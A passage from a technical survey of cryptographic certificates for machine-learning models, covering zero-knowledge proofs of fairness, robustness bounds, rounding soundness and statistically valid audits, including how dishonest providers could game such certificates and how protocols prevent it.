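On one core of a laptop, the proof took 3 milliseconds for logistic regression on the Adult data and 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights. The larger proof was about 1.2 GB, a size Zhang and colleagues attribute to the commitment scheme they chose.

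One suggestion is to take the statistics from a census bureau. If the right figures aren't public, another organisation could calculate them from private data and prove that it did so correctly, which took 13.6 seconds for the Adult dataset. The lender can't tune its model to data it has never seen. But published census tables are unlikely to include the largest distance of any one person from the average, and loan applicants aren't a random sample of the population.

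### Checking decisions during service

In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) argue that a test on fixed data can't guarantee fairness once the applicants change or the lender misbehaves. Their system, OATH, checks the gap between groups in the decisions that real applicants receive.

Before serving anyone, the lender trains a model to score applicants, then sets a cut-off for each group so that the gap on a calibration set stays within the limit. The lender commits to the model, the cut-offs and the calibration set, and proves the count as in the direct method. To apply separate cut-offs, the lender must take each applicant's group into account. Where the law forbids this, the lender would have to use the same cut-off for everyone and find another way to meet the limit.

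During service, each applicant signs her application, and the lender returns a signed decision. She then sends the auditor a commitment, which is a hash of the application, the decision and some random bits that she and the lender generated together. If the records later disagree, the signatures show whether the lender or the applicant cheated. This takes about a quarter of a second regardless of the model, because the lender doesn't have to prove anything yet.

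Later, the auditor and the lender carry out the audit without the applicants. The public statement contains the limit, the commitment to the model and the applicants' hashes. The witness contains the weights, applications and decisions. The lender commits to all the applications and decisions and proves that the gap is within the limit. The same number of applications is then picked at random from each group, and for each one the lender proves that the certified model made the decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash. The auditor learns how many people in each group applied, but not what they wrote.

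To make a gap of 0.12 look like 0.05, the lender would have to falsify at least 3.5% of the records in one of the groups. If the audit checks ν applications per group, the chance that it misses all the false ones is at most

(1 − 0.07/2)^ν

With 100 checks per group, the chance of escaping detection is 2.8%. Franzese and colleagues used 3,800 per group, so a lender that hides even one percentage point has about a five in a billion chance of escaping.

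OATH was tested with logistic regression on five datasets, including credit card defaults and German loans. The first certificate took between 10 and 157 seconds, and the audit took about 83 minutes, most of it spent comparing records with hashes. For a network with 42.5 million weights, the OATH paper estimates that proving each decision separately would take 535 seconds per decision. OATH would need about 10 seconds per decision if the audit were spread over a million decisions, or 115 days in total. Zhang and colleagues contrast this figure with FairZK's 343 seconds, but FairZK produces only one loose score in that time, while OATH's total would cover a million actual decisions.

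Applicants supply their own group labels, and Franzese and colleagues assume the labels are truthful because false statements on a loan application carry legal penalties. Wrong labels would tend to make the lender look fairer than it is. If one in ten people in each group gave the wrong label, a gap of 0.12 would appear as 0.096.

OATH also needs someone to confirm that the applicants exist. Otherwise, the lender in the running example could invent 156 people in group Q and approve them all. Its approval rate for Q would rise from 48% to just over 55%, and the gap would fall below five points.

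Equalised odds is harder to check while the model is in use, because the auditor would have to wait months or years to learn who repaid, and would never learn whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. The pseudocode for equalised odds in the 2024 version of *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* divides each kind of error by everyone in the group, but the definition calls for dividing by only those who repaid or only those who defaulted. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and the lender approves 100 of 500 defaulters in one and 80 of 200 in the other. The approval rates for defaulters are 20% and 40%, but the pseudocode would compare 10% with 8% and find a gap of two points instead of 20. This may be a slip, but auditors should check the formula as well as the name of the metric.

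### Favourable data and favourable metrics

A provider that chooses the data or the metric can obtain a valid certificate for an unfair model. How easily it can do so depends on where the data and the group labels come from.

| System | What the certificate limits | Who supplies the group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | How much each question in a tree reveals about the group, in the training data | The lender |
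| FairZK | A score based on the weights and population statistics | Whoever compiles the statistics |
| OATH | The gap in actual decisions | The applicants, once service begins |

Confidential-PROFITT is the most exposed to forged data, and Luck and colleagues class it as vulnerable. Without inventing any people, the lender could shuffle the group labels before committing to the records, so that each "group" became a random mixture of both. Almost none of the tree's questions would then help predict the label, so nearly any tree would pass. Supporters can reply that the design examines the data that produced the tree, so there is no separate audit set for anyone to pick. That reply is convincing only if an outside body signs the records, including the group labels.

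FairZK stops the lender from choosing the data, if the statistics come from an independent source. The lender still has some choice in what to compare its score with. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the score for the size of the network or comparing it with the scores of public models, and a lender could pick whichever comparison made its model seem fair.

In OATH, the lender normally chooses the calibration set, so Luck and colleagues consider the first certificate open to forgery too. They add that OATH can use the applicants' own data instead. An unrepresentative calibration set would show up in the audit, but only after the lender had refused people unfairly. The lender can also influence who applies. If it advertised mainly to the wealthier members of group Q, the gap would shrink without any change to the model.

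Letting the auditor supply the data also has drawbacks. According to Franzese and colleagues, collecting it is slow and expensive, and a dishonest auditor could manipulate it to make an honest lender fail. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating the test data openly using random coin tosses, so that neither side can steer the result. The certificate can be ready before the first real applicant arrives. With 10,000 test cases and an XGBoost model of 100 trees, the proof took 42 seconds. However, somebody has to decide how to generate realistic applicants, and a model that treats invented people fairly may not treat real ones fairly. *ZK-SR117* proposes random sampling to stop a bank from picking its best applications, but its experiments don't test how well this works.

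The lender can privately calculate the gap, the ratio and the error rates for sex, age and ethnicity, then publish a certificate only for the one it passes. No system can prevent this on its own, but the auditor can by specifying the metric, the groups and the limit in advance. She could also ask for several metrics at once. Running the model takes up far more of the proof than counting the results, so extra counts should add little to the proof.

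A fairness certificate covers only the groups named in its statement, so the groups need to be chosen carefully. Suppose a lender approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women in ethnic group P, but 40% of the men and 60% of the women in ethnic group Q. If all four combinations are equally large, men and women both have a 50% approval rate, and so do P and Q. The lender could certify a gap of zero for sex and for ethnicity, even though women in P are 20 percentage points less likely to get a loan than women in Q. To rule this out, an auditor has to include the combinations of sex and ethnicity in the statement.

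## Can a property be proved for every input in a region?

A property can be proved for every input in a region if the network is small and the region is simple. A prover can calculate limits on the model's output that hold for every input within stated bounds, and then prove that it calculated them correctly. Testing can't replace such a proof because even a simple region can contain too many inputs to test. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and if each pixel can take any of five neighbouring shades, the picture has about 10^548 versions.

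### Robustness and individual fairness

A model is locally robust at an input x₀ if small changes to x₀ never change its decision. For a chosen distance ε, this means

f(θ, x) = f(θ, x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

These inputs form a box around x₀. Suppose the lender puts incomes and debts on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.1. The box for an applicant at (0.5, 0.2) runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in income and from 0.1 to 0.3 in debts. If the model is robust in this box, mistakes of up to 0.1 in her figures could not have changed the decision.

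Local individual fairness also lets sensitive features, such as sex or ethnic group, change freely while the other features stay within ε. If changing only an applicant's ethnic group would turn an approval into a refusal, the model isn't individually fair to that applicant for any ε.

Both definitions compare the model's decisions with each other, not with the right decision, so a model that refuses everyone satisfies them. Individual fairness also doesn't rule out proxies. The lender's model without the group column was individually fair to everyone when their postcode was held fixed, but it favoured one group through the postcode.

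### Calculating the bounds

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2 and −1, so it calculates z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ from income x₁ and debts x₂. In the applicant's box, z₁ is lowest when income is lowest and debts are highest:

Lowest: 2·0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5

Highest: 2·0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

Two short sums therefore cover the infinitely many points in the box. The next step applies ReLU, the function max(0, z). ReLU never falls as z rises, so applying it to the two ends of the interval is enough. The interval [0.5, 1.1] stays the same, while [−0.4, 0.6] would become [0, 0.6].

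These bounds are exact, but they loosen in the next layer. Suppose a second neuron calculates z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [0.1, 0.5], so ReLU leaves it unchanged too. The next layer subtracts the second result from the first:

Lowest: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

Highest: 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0

But (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) is just x₁, so the output lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The calculated range is five times too wide because it combines the lowest z₁ with the highest z₂. No applicant has both, since the lowest z₁ requires debts of 0.3 and the highest z₂ requires debts of 0.1. If the lender approves every score above 0.3, it approves everyone in the box, but these bounds can't prove it. The excess can also multiply with depth. If each layer made the range twice as wide as necessary, the bounds after ten layers would be 1,024 times too wide.

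Loose bounds leave many true claims unproved, though they don't make false claims provable. The CROWN algorithm gets tighter bounds by writing them as formulas in the original inputs. In the example, it keeps the formulas 2x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so the x₂ terms cancel and the result is exactly [0.4, 0.6].

CROWN still loses precision at any ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive, because no straight line matches the function on both sides of zero. For the interval [−0.4, 0.6], its upper bound is the line 0.6z + 0.24, which is exact at both ends but gives 0.24 at z = 0, where the true value is 0.

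An exact method could treat each neuron's negative and positive cases separately, but 20 such neurons already produce about a million combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every network.

### A certificate for each applicant

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each customer a decision and a fairness certificate for her own application. The system calculates how large ε can be instead of testing a fixed value. Features are measured in standard deviations, so an ε of 0.5 would allow, for example, a change of 0.3 in income together with a change of 0.4 in debts.

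The method relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides all possible applications into flat-sided regions and that its output within each region is a linear formula. The algorithm starts in the applicant's region and crosses the nearest side first, then the next nearest, until it reaches a side where the decision changes. It repeats this for every value of the sensitive features and reports the shortest distance it finds.

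FairProof measures the distance to the plane that contains a side rather than to the side itself. This distance is easier to prove and never greater, so the resulting ε may be too small, but this shortcut can't make it too large. The public statement contains the application, the decision, ε and the commitment to the weights. The proof shows that the algorithm started in the right region, measured the distances correctly, crossed the sides in the right order and stopped at a change of decision. The only other thing it reveals about the weights is how many sides the algorithm crossed.

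Yadav and colleagues tested networks with at most ten hidden neurons on data about credit card defaults, German loans and US incomes. The average proof took between 1.2 and 4.9 minutes per application, plus 0.7 to 3.6 minutes of work that the lender can do in advance. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would need 82 hours of computing each day for the slowest model, excluding the advance work. Every applicant gets a certificate, but the ε in it may be too small to be very useful.

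The published pseudocode seems to lack a step. Suppose a model approves everyone for whom

income + 3·man − 1.5 > 0

where income is in standard deviations from the average and "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women. With an average income, a man scores 1.5 and a woman scores −1.5, so he gets the loan and she doesn't. Both are 1.5 standard deviations of income away from a different decision, and the pseudocode would report an ε of 1.5. It never compares the two decisions with each other, so it would certify a model that discriminates by sex alone. The software itself may make this comparison, but an auditor should insist that the statement includes it. The extra proof would be short, because it only has to run the network once for each value of the sensitive features.

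### Bounds inside a proof

FairProof's preparation covers every region of the network, and each extra neuron can double the number of regions. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a system called PANDA, which proves CROWN's bounds instead. The public statement contains the input x₀, the distance ε, the network's architecture, a commitment to the weights, and inequalities that the output must satisfy throughout the box. For a picture of a 3, one inequality might be that the score for 8 never exceeds the score for 3. The witness consists of the weights and every bound CROWN calculated.

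The prover first runs CROWN in the ordinary way, including its slow search for good lines. The proof then only has to show that the lines are valid. For ReLU, it checks the upper line at the two ends of the interval:

0.6·(−0.4) + 0.24 = 0

0.6·0.6 + 0.24 = 0.6

ReLU only bends upwards, so a line that meets it at both ends of a neuron's interval can't pass below it in between. For networks that use S-shaped curves instead, PANDA checks the two ends and the two points where the curve is as steep as the line, because the gap between line and curve can't reach its minimum anywhere else. A point where the slopes match may lie outside the interval, and revealing this would leak information about the weights, so PANDA uses conditions that don't depend on where those points lie.

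Zhong and colleagues ran 100 tests for each model, using one processor core:

| Task | Network | Time per proof | Certified out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 4 layers, 1,024 neurons wide | 172 to 334 seconds | 97 to 100 |
| Rating the risk in medical questions | 2 layers, 128 neurons wide | 23 seconds | 54 |
| Choosing safe actions for a lunar robot | 3 layers, 64 neurons wide | 37 seconds | 18 |
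| Telling human from machine-written text | 2 layers, 128 neurons wide | 20 seconds | 3 |

Checking one proof for the digit networks, which have 2.9 million weights, takes 9 to 14 seconds. CROWN takes less than half a second on the same networks, and keeping the weights secret makes the work roughly 400 to 700 times slower.

The share of certified inputs varies far more than the times, and is highest for the largest networks. PANDA confirmed every case that CROWN had certified, so the failures come from CROWN. When CROWN fails, either the model isn't robust at that input or the bounds are too loose, and the result doesn't show which. This leaves 97 of the 100 cases unresolved for the model that detects machine-written text.

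Zhong and colleagues also ran FairProof, after rewriting a part that its developers hadn't released. On FairProof's own ten-neuron network for US incomes, FairProof took 66 seconds and PANDA took 35. On a digit network with only 20 hidden neurons, FairProof produced no proof in five attempts. Four ran for over an hour, and the fifth used up 512 GB of memory.

The PANDA prototype can't yet keep a model secret. Zhong and colleagues kept it simple by leaving out the steps that make the proofs zero-knowledge, though they estimate that adding them would increase the time only by a small factor. A more serious problem is that PANDA can't guarantee its bounds stay correct after rounding.

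### How rounding can certify a falsehood

Suppose a lender's model adds up three risk factors, each with a weight of 0.7. The lender wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.0 for applicants whose factors are all at most 0.5. The highest possible total is 3·0.7·0.5 = 1.05, so the claim is false, and a bound calculated with exact numbers would show this.

The proof, however, uses fixed-point arithmetic. If it keeps one decimal place and rounds down, each product of 0.35 becomes 0.3, and the three products add up to 0.9, which is within the limit. The certificate is therefore false, even though the lender followed the procedure exactly and the proof is valid.

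Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) found in *Azkaban* that earlier systems had overlooked a problem with rounding. The bounding method is sound for real numbers, and the proof system is sound for the equations it checks, but neither guarantees that the rounded equations still give a true bound. Fixed-point arithmetic makes this worse because it usually loses more precision than the floating-point arithmetic of ordinary programs.

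Real systems round more finely than in the example, but the errors can add up. With 14 binary digits after the point, each rounding loses less than 1/16,384. If the system rounds every term in a sum of 1,024 terms, the total loss could reach 0.06, and later layers can magnify it. A dishonest lender could look for weights whose rounding errors all benefit it.

The repair is outward rounding, which means rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down. In the example, each 0.35 becomes 0.4, the total is 1.2, and the lender gets no certificate. If a weight doesn't fit the scale, it becomes a small interval, so 0.73 would turn into [0.7, 0.8]. The proof also has to show that the lender rounded in the right direction. For this, the lender supplies the remainder. In hundredths, the two directions look like this:

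Down: 35 = 10·3 + 5

Up: 35 = 10·4 − 5

A lookup table then confirms that the hidden remainder is between 0 and 9.

Outward rounding loosens the bounds, so it can prevent true claims from being proved. If the limit were 1.1 instead of 1.0, the claim would be true, but the calculated total of 1.2 would still exceed the limit. With two digits after the decimal point, the products would be exact and the lender would get its certificate. Using more digits makes the proof longer, so the provider must weigh proving time against the share of inputs it can certify.

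Azkaban provides interval operations, including division and long sums of products, that remain sound in the whole-number arithmetic that proof systems use. It handles ordinary feed-forward networks and convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Das and colleagues report that it proves individual fairness up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system and works on much larger models.

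According to Zhong and colleagues, PANDA is faster than Azkaban and its proofs are much smaller, but only experiments support its handling of rounding. Its bounds differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3% with 14-bit numbers, and by 12.6% with 8-bit numbers on FairProof's network. These tests couldn't have revealed a false certificate, because Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already certified. They acknowledge that they haven't proved the rounding sound, and suggest adopting Azkaban's approach. Until PANDA does so, an auditor should prefer Azkaban, because PANDA's certificates might be false.

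Ordinary verification tools, which can see the weights, have similar trouble with floating-point numbers. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary experiments in which several leading tools gave unsound results, and proposes a solver that accounts for rounding.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a bound that is correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic may not hold for the network the provider runs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first. A network can use such differences to behave well on the tester's machine and badly on another. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic,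 and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. A certificate therefore has to specify the arithmetic as well as the weights.

### What the certificate covers

If the bounds are sound, this kind of certificate gives the strongest guarantee about behaviour currently available from any certificate. It rules out every exception in the region, including any that the provider planted on purpose. For example, a lender that secretly refused everyone with an income of exactly 0.4837 couldn't get a certificate that every input in a box is approved if the box included that income.

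The certificate covers only inputs inside the box, though, and the next applicant needs a new one. Yadav and colleagues list several methods that check individual fairness for all possible applicants, but the checker has to see the weights. As with group fairness, a provider could publish only its favourable certificates, so the auditor should choose both the applicants and ε, and ask how many attempts at certification failed.

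A box is also a crude way to describe which inputs are similar. If an applicant moves house, her new postcode may put her outside the box even though her finances haven't changed. Text is harder still, because a network receives a sentence as a list of numbers. Most points in a box around that list don't correspond to any sentence, and a simple rewording may lie far outside the box. The medical certificates in PANDA's tests therefore don't guarantee that a patient who phrases her question differently gets the same risk rating.

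Size is another limit. By 2018, researchers who could see the weights could verify image networks with more than 88,000 hidden neurons within minutes. PANDA's largest networks have about 3,000 hidden neurons. The language model in Solberg's experiments has 32 billion weights, about 11,000 times as many as the largest of those networks. CROWN's computation time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, so doubling both makes it take 32 times as long. Faster computers would shorten that time, but they wouldn't fix bounds that become too loose to be useful in a deep network.

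Yadav and colleagues suggest that a provider could certify only the last few layers of a large model. This would make the proof manageable, but the box would contain values from inside the network instead of applications, so it would be hard to tell which applicants it covered.

For a language model, the main obstacle may be defining the property. The lender can express its rule as an inequality, for example that the score for approval stays above the score for refusal. There is no accepted formula for "harmless", because whether a reply does harm depends on what it means, who reads it and what they do next. A provider could train a second network to rate replies for harm and prove that the rating stays below some limit for every prompt in a region. But the certificate would cover only the rating, so a harmful reply that the second network rated too low would still pass.

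## When does a certified test result hold for new cases?

A certified test result holds for new cases if the auditor drew the test cases at random from the same population as the new cases, after the provider had committed to its model. The model's true error rate is then very probably within a few percentage points of the measured one. If the provider saw the test cases first, the certificate can be valid even if the model is wrong about most new cases.

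### The list and the population

Suppose the auditor wants the lender's model to be wrong about at most 5% of applicants. She can't test it on everyone who might ever apply, so she uses an audit set A of, say, 1,000 past applicants. Luck and colleagues distinguish between a property f, which the lender can prove, and a property F, which the auditor cares about. For accuracy, with an error limit t, they are:

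f(θ, A) = 1 if the model is wrong about at most a share t of the applicants in A

F(θ) = 1 if the model is wrong about at most a share t of the whole population

Soundness covers only the public statement. Whether "the committed model is wrong about at most 5% of these 1,000 people" is true doesn't depend on how the model treats anyone else. The proof of that statement is already correct, so a better proof system would not help to infer F from f. That inference requires statistics.

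A certified test result normally holds for new cases because a random sample tends to resemble the population, but only if the model doesn't depend on the sample. A provider who knows the audit set in advance can fit the model to it, so that the model does well on the 1,000 people in the set and treats everyone else however the provider likes. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that saves money by refusing claims and wants to hide this from its auditor.

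They tried this on six standard datasets, including the German loan and credit card default data that many fairness papers use. One decision tree could be certified as over 99% accurate on the audit set but was less than 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same population. On three datasets, they also produced models whose gap in positive decisions between men and women was close to zero on the audit set and close to 100 percentage points on new cases. The attacks still worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set.

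Neural networks were harder to manipulate. In a preliminary experiment on US employment data, their accuracy averaged 89% on the audit set and 70% on new cases. The gap is still far too large for an auditor to ignore, but it suggests that the 99% and 30% figures shouldn't be applied to every kind of model.

A proof of training doesn't prevent any of this, because all the cheating is in the choice of data. Comparing the training data with the audit set doesn't reliably help either. Luck and colleagues proved that a provider can always get past a common statistical test that compares averages. In their experiments, a test that compares variances also missed the manipulation.

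### How many published schemes are exposed

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six let the provider choose the data that the certificate depends on: Confidential-PROFITT, Confidential-DPproof and P2NIA. In P2NIA, the provider generates an artificial audit set from its own training data.

The other three vulnerable schemes prove accuracy, and their descriptions don't specify when the provider first sees the audit set. All three suggest using a public dataset, which the provider could have downloaded before training. This flaw is easy to fix, since the proofs would work just as well with an audit set the provider hadn't seen.

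Of the three schemes that resisted the attack, FairProof issues a separate certificate for each applicant and OATH can fall back on real applications. In the third, which Kang and colleagues published in 2022, the provider commits to its model and the client commits to a test set. Both then pay a deposit before the client reveals the test cases. A provider that can't prove the promised accuracy loses its deposit. But all three schemes prove their results only for the cases they check, with no formal guarantee for the population.

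### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues' repair puts the steps in a fixed order:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model, c = Commit(θ; r).
2. The auditor draws n applicants at random from the population and sends them to the lender as the audit set A.
3. The lender proves that it knows θ and r that open c, and that θ passes the test on A.

The model is already fixed when the auditor draws A, so each applicant in A is like the toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the model's true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n such tosses is likely to stray from that rate:

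Pr[the error on A differs from the true error by δ or more] ≤ 2·exp(−2nδ²)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the limit is about 0.0007. To get the same limit with a margin of one percentage point, the auditor would need 40,000 applicants, because halving δ requires four times as many cases.

Sampling error can also hurt an honest lender. If the true error is exactly 5% and the pass mark is 5%, the lender will fail about half the time through bad luck. Luck and colleagues therefore set the pass mark at t + δ and guarantee only a relaxed property, which they write as F̃, that the true error is at most t + 2δ. With t = 0.05 and δ = 0.02:

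| True error | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| At most 5% | The model passes, except with probability 0.0007 |
| Between 5% and 9% | The model may pass or fail |
| Above 9% | The model fails, except with probability 0.0007 |

The pass mark in this example is 7%. An auditor who needs a guarantee of 5% would have to set t at 1% and the pass mark at 3%, so a lender whose true error was 4% would probably fail.

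The theorem covers any property that the auditor can test on a sample. Suppose a model that has F fails the test with probability at most p₁, and a model that lacks F̃ passes with probability at most p₂. Then an honest lender whose model has F fails with probability at most p₁. A lender whose model lacks F̃ passes with probability at most about p₂ + κ, where κ is the small chance that the proof system accepts a false proof.

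Proving this is not immediate, because several models can in principle fit the same c, and the lender might pick one after seeing A. In the proof, we imagine rewinding the lender to just after its commitment and giving it a fresh audit set. Knowledge soundness lets us extract a model from the lender each time. If the two models differ, the lender has opened one commitment in two ways, which binding rules out in practice. If they are the same, the lender had settled on that model before the second audit set existed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

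0.0007 is the chance that a bad model passes one audit, not the chance that a model that passed is bad. If a lender submits 100 bad models and gets a fresh audit for each, the chance that at least one passes may be as high as 7%. The auditor should limit the number of attempts or publish the failures alongside the certificate.

### What this means for the five-point rule

Testing fairness takes many more cases than testing accuracy, because the auditor has to estimate two rates and both estimates can be off. For the gap in approval rates, Luck and colleagues set the pass mark at t + 2δ and guarantee a true gap of at most t + 4δ. The chance of error is at most 4·exp(−2mδ²), where m is the number of applicants from the smaller group.

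Suppose the lender proves a gap of at most five points on 1,000 applicants from each group. If the auditor accepts a 0.1% chance of error, δ is 0.064, and the certificate guarantees only that the true gap is below about 18 points. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between the groups, instead of to each group separately, lowers this bound to about 14 points.

To guarantee a true gap of at most five points with a pass mark of four, the auditor would need about 166,000 applicants from each group by the published formula, or 76,000 by the more careful one. If one group made up only a tenth of all applicants, a simple random sample would have to be ten times the per-group number, so the auditor should sample each group separately. Finding enough suitable applicants would probably be harder than producing the proof, which is manageable for a small model. At the speed of ZK-SR117,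 the design for US bank supervision, a proof covering 332,000 applications would take about 22 minutes.

The auditor also has to be able to sample from the population the model will be used on. If she draws from last year's applicants, the guarantee covers people like them, and it weakens if this year's applicants are different. The method doesn't extend to differential privacy certificates, since no audit set can show how a model was trained.

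### Why the auditor needs new cases each time

The lender sees the audit set in step 2. This doesn't affect the current audit, because the lender has already committed to its model. But if the same set is used to certify an updated model later, the lender could train the update on it, and the result would again mean nothing for new applicants. Any other lender that obtains the set could do the same.

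Luck and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The auditor can collect new cases for every audit. She can use secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their data, so the lender never sees the list. Or she can check the decisions that real customers receive, as OATH does.

Even a hidden list can't be reused safely forever, because the results reveal something about it. If the auditor reports exact scores, a lender can submit slightly different models, keep the changes that raise the score, and gradually fit its model to the list without ever seeing it. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" is much safer. If the lender stops at its first pass, k attempts on the same hidden list make an undeserved pass at most k times as likely.

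### The same order for language models

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) describes a way to certify test results for language models. The auditor first decides what to measure and which values are acceptable. The provider then commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. Finally, the provider proves the value its model achieves on those texts. The measure can be how well the model predicts the texts, the difference between its results on two sets of texts, or a score for refusing harmful requests.

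A certified test result depends heavily on which texts the auditor chooses. The paper cites earlier work in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's prediction error (its loss) on that type of text from 1.32 to 0.99. Such training also raised the loss on the model's original type of text from 1.19 to 1.63. If the auditor had chosen only biomedical texts, the certificate would have shown the improvement but not the damage.

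*zkLLMPoT*'s soundness theorem guarantees only f, the value on the chosen texts, and not F, the value over the population. To bound F, the auditor has to draw the texts at random and apply a bound such as Hoeffding's, which requires each case to count for somewhere between 0 and 1. The usual loss doesn't meet this requirement because the loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and this has no upper limit. The auditor could cap the loss or count right and wrong answers instead. She also has to treat a text of 512 tokens as one case, since the tokens in a text depend on each other.

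The reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each time is a sum of separate measurements of the main operations, not a measurement of a complete proof. The researchers ran these operations on artificial numbers with the dimensions of a 512-token text. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the provider has to do this only once.

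At these speeds, the provider would need five to seven days to prove a random sample of 10,000 texts one at a time for the smaller models, and about 15 days for the largest. Checking takes under half a second per text, but the proofs for the smaller models would take up at least 170 GB. The paper warns against reading such a certificate as a broader guarantee that the model is safe or suitable for a particular use.

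### Letting the provider do most of the testing

For many properties of language models, judging the answers takes more work than collecting the questions. A doctor may need ten minutes to decide whether a medical answer is dangerous. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) counts the two kinds of work separately and shifts most of the judging to the provider, whom the auditor doesn't have to trust. In an interactive proof of proximity, a prover convinces a checker that a claim is approximately true, and the checker examines only a small part of the evidence.

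Suppose a provider claims that 5% of its model's answers are harmful, and the auditor wants to detect whether the true rate differs from that by more than four percentage points. In the simplest version of the method, she draws about 38,000 questions at random and sends them to the provider. The provider runs the model on them, has people judge every answer, and returns the verdicts. The auditor checks that the share of harmful answers is within two points of the claimed 5%, then picks 688 of the questions at random and judges those answers herself.

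With a sample of this size, the harmful share is very probably within one point of the true rate. If the true rate is more than four points off, the provider therefore has to falsify more than one verdict in 100 to get within two points of its claim. The chance that all 688 checks miss the false verdicts is at most

0.99^688 ≈ 0.001

To catch an error of size g, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² questions but only about 1/g judgements of her own. Halving g to two points would require four times as many questions but only twice as many judgements.

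Couteau and colleagues proved that no conversation with the provider can reduce the number of questions below the order of 1/g², unless the rate is close to 0 or 100%. A dishonest provider can always act as an honest one would if the population were different, so the auditor can only tell the two populations apart from her own sample. Rates near zero need fewer questions because a single counterexample disproves a claim that something never happens. For example, if a provider claims that its model never gives a harmful answer, and none of the answers to 691 random questions is harmful, the auditor can rule out a rate above 1% with 99.9% confidence.

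The auditor can save more work if a public program generates the questions. Both sides can then produce the same questions from a short seed, and she has to generate only the ones she checks. If the seed comes from a lottery draw held after the provider has fixed its model, the provider can test the model once and any number of auditors can check the results. The questions can be public and reused, but only for that model and for criteria chosen before the draw.

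When the test questions are generated, the certified result applies to generated questions. If the generated and real populations differ by up to three percentage points in total, any overall rate can be off by up to three points. The error can be larger for small groups, because all three points could fall within a group that makes up 5% of the population, affecting more than half of it. Couteau and colleagues' method doesn't measure this difference, so the auditor needs other evidence that the generator is realistic.

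They also assume that the model stays the same throughout the audit, and they name using cryptographic proofs to enforce this as one of the most important directions for future work. For example, the provider could commit to the model first, return all its answers, and then prove only the answers that the auditor picks for checking. At *zkLLMPoT*'s fastest speed, 688 proofs would take about eight hours, compared with 18 days for all 38,000. The provider would have to reveal the model's answers to the auditor, but not its weights.

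### When the judges disagree

The simple method fails if the provider and the auditor judge answers differently. If their judges honestly disagree about 1% of answers, the auditor will find about seven mismatches in her 688 checks, even though the provider hasn't lied. Couteau and colleagues note that such disagreements are particularly common in evaluations of safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness.

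One solution is to reject small mismatches less often than large ones. The provider states the total score for all the answers, then splits it into smaller and smaller sums until a single randomly chosen answer remains. The auditor scores that answer herself and rejects the claim with a probability equal to the difference between her score and the provider's. Repeating the check distinguishes a false claim from honest disagreement, because a false total forces larger differences on average.

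This works only if the disagreement is small enough. Suppose the two sides may disagree completely about a share ρ of the answers, and by at most γ (on a scale from 0 to 1) about the rest. Their average disagreement is then at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)·γ

and the gap the auditor can work with shrinks from g to g − 2κ. For yes-or-no verdicts γ is zero, so κ equals ρ. In the example with a gap of four points, a disagreement of 1% leaves two points and makes the audit about four times as much work for both sides. A disagreement of 1.5% makes it 16 times as much. At 2% nothing is left of the gap, and the method no longer gives a guarantee.

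This restriction is severe when people disagree about the answers. If the judges disagreed about 10% of answers, the gap would have to exceed 20 points, so the auditor couldn't be sure of catching a provider that claimed a harmful rate of 5% unless the true rate was above 25%. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the disagreements favour the provider, but a dishonest provider would try to make that happen by hiring lenient judges.

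Clearer instructions for the judges would help. The two sides could also agree to use the same automated judge, which would remove the disagreement but not the judge's mistakes.

### Predicting performance without new cases

Sometimes the auditor can't get new cases. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* proposes a score that the provider can calculate from the model and its training data alone. The score is based on sharpness, which is how much a model's error on its training data rises when its weights change slightly. Many experiments have found that models in "flat" regions, where small changes make little difference, tend to do better on new data.

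Older measures examine the model at one point, and a model can look flat there but sit right next to a sharp region. Directional sharpness instead gives the model a short series of pushes. At each step t, a public seed selects a small batch of training records, and the prover calculates the batch's error Lₜ and the sharpness sₜ. It then adjusts the weights with SAM, a training method that seeks out flat regions. After five or ten steps, the score is the standard deviation of

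log(sₜ² / Lₜ)

A low score means the model stayed stable under the pushes. The certificate proves that the score for the committed training data is below a public threshold.

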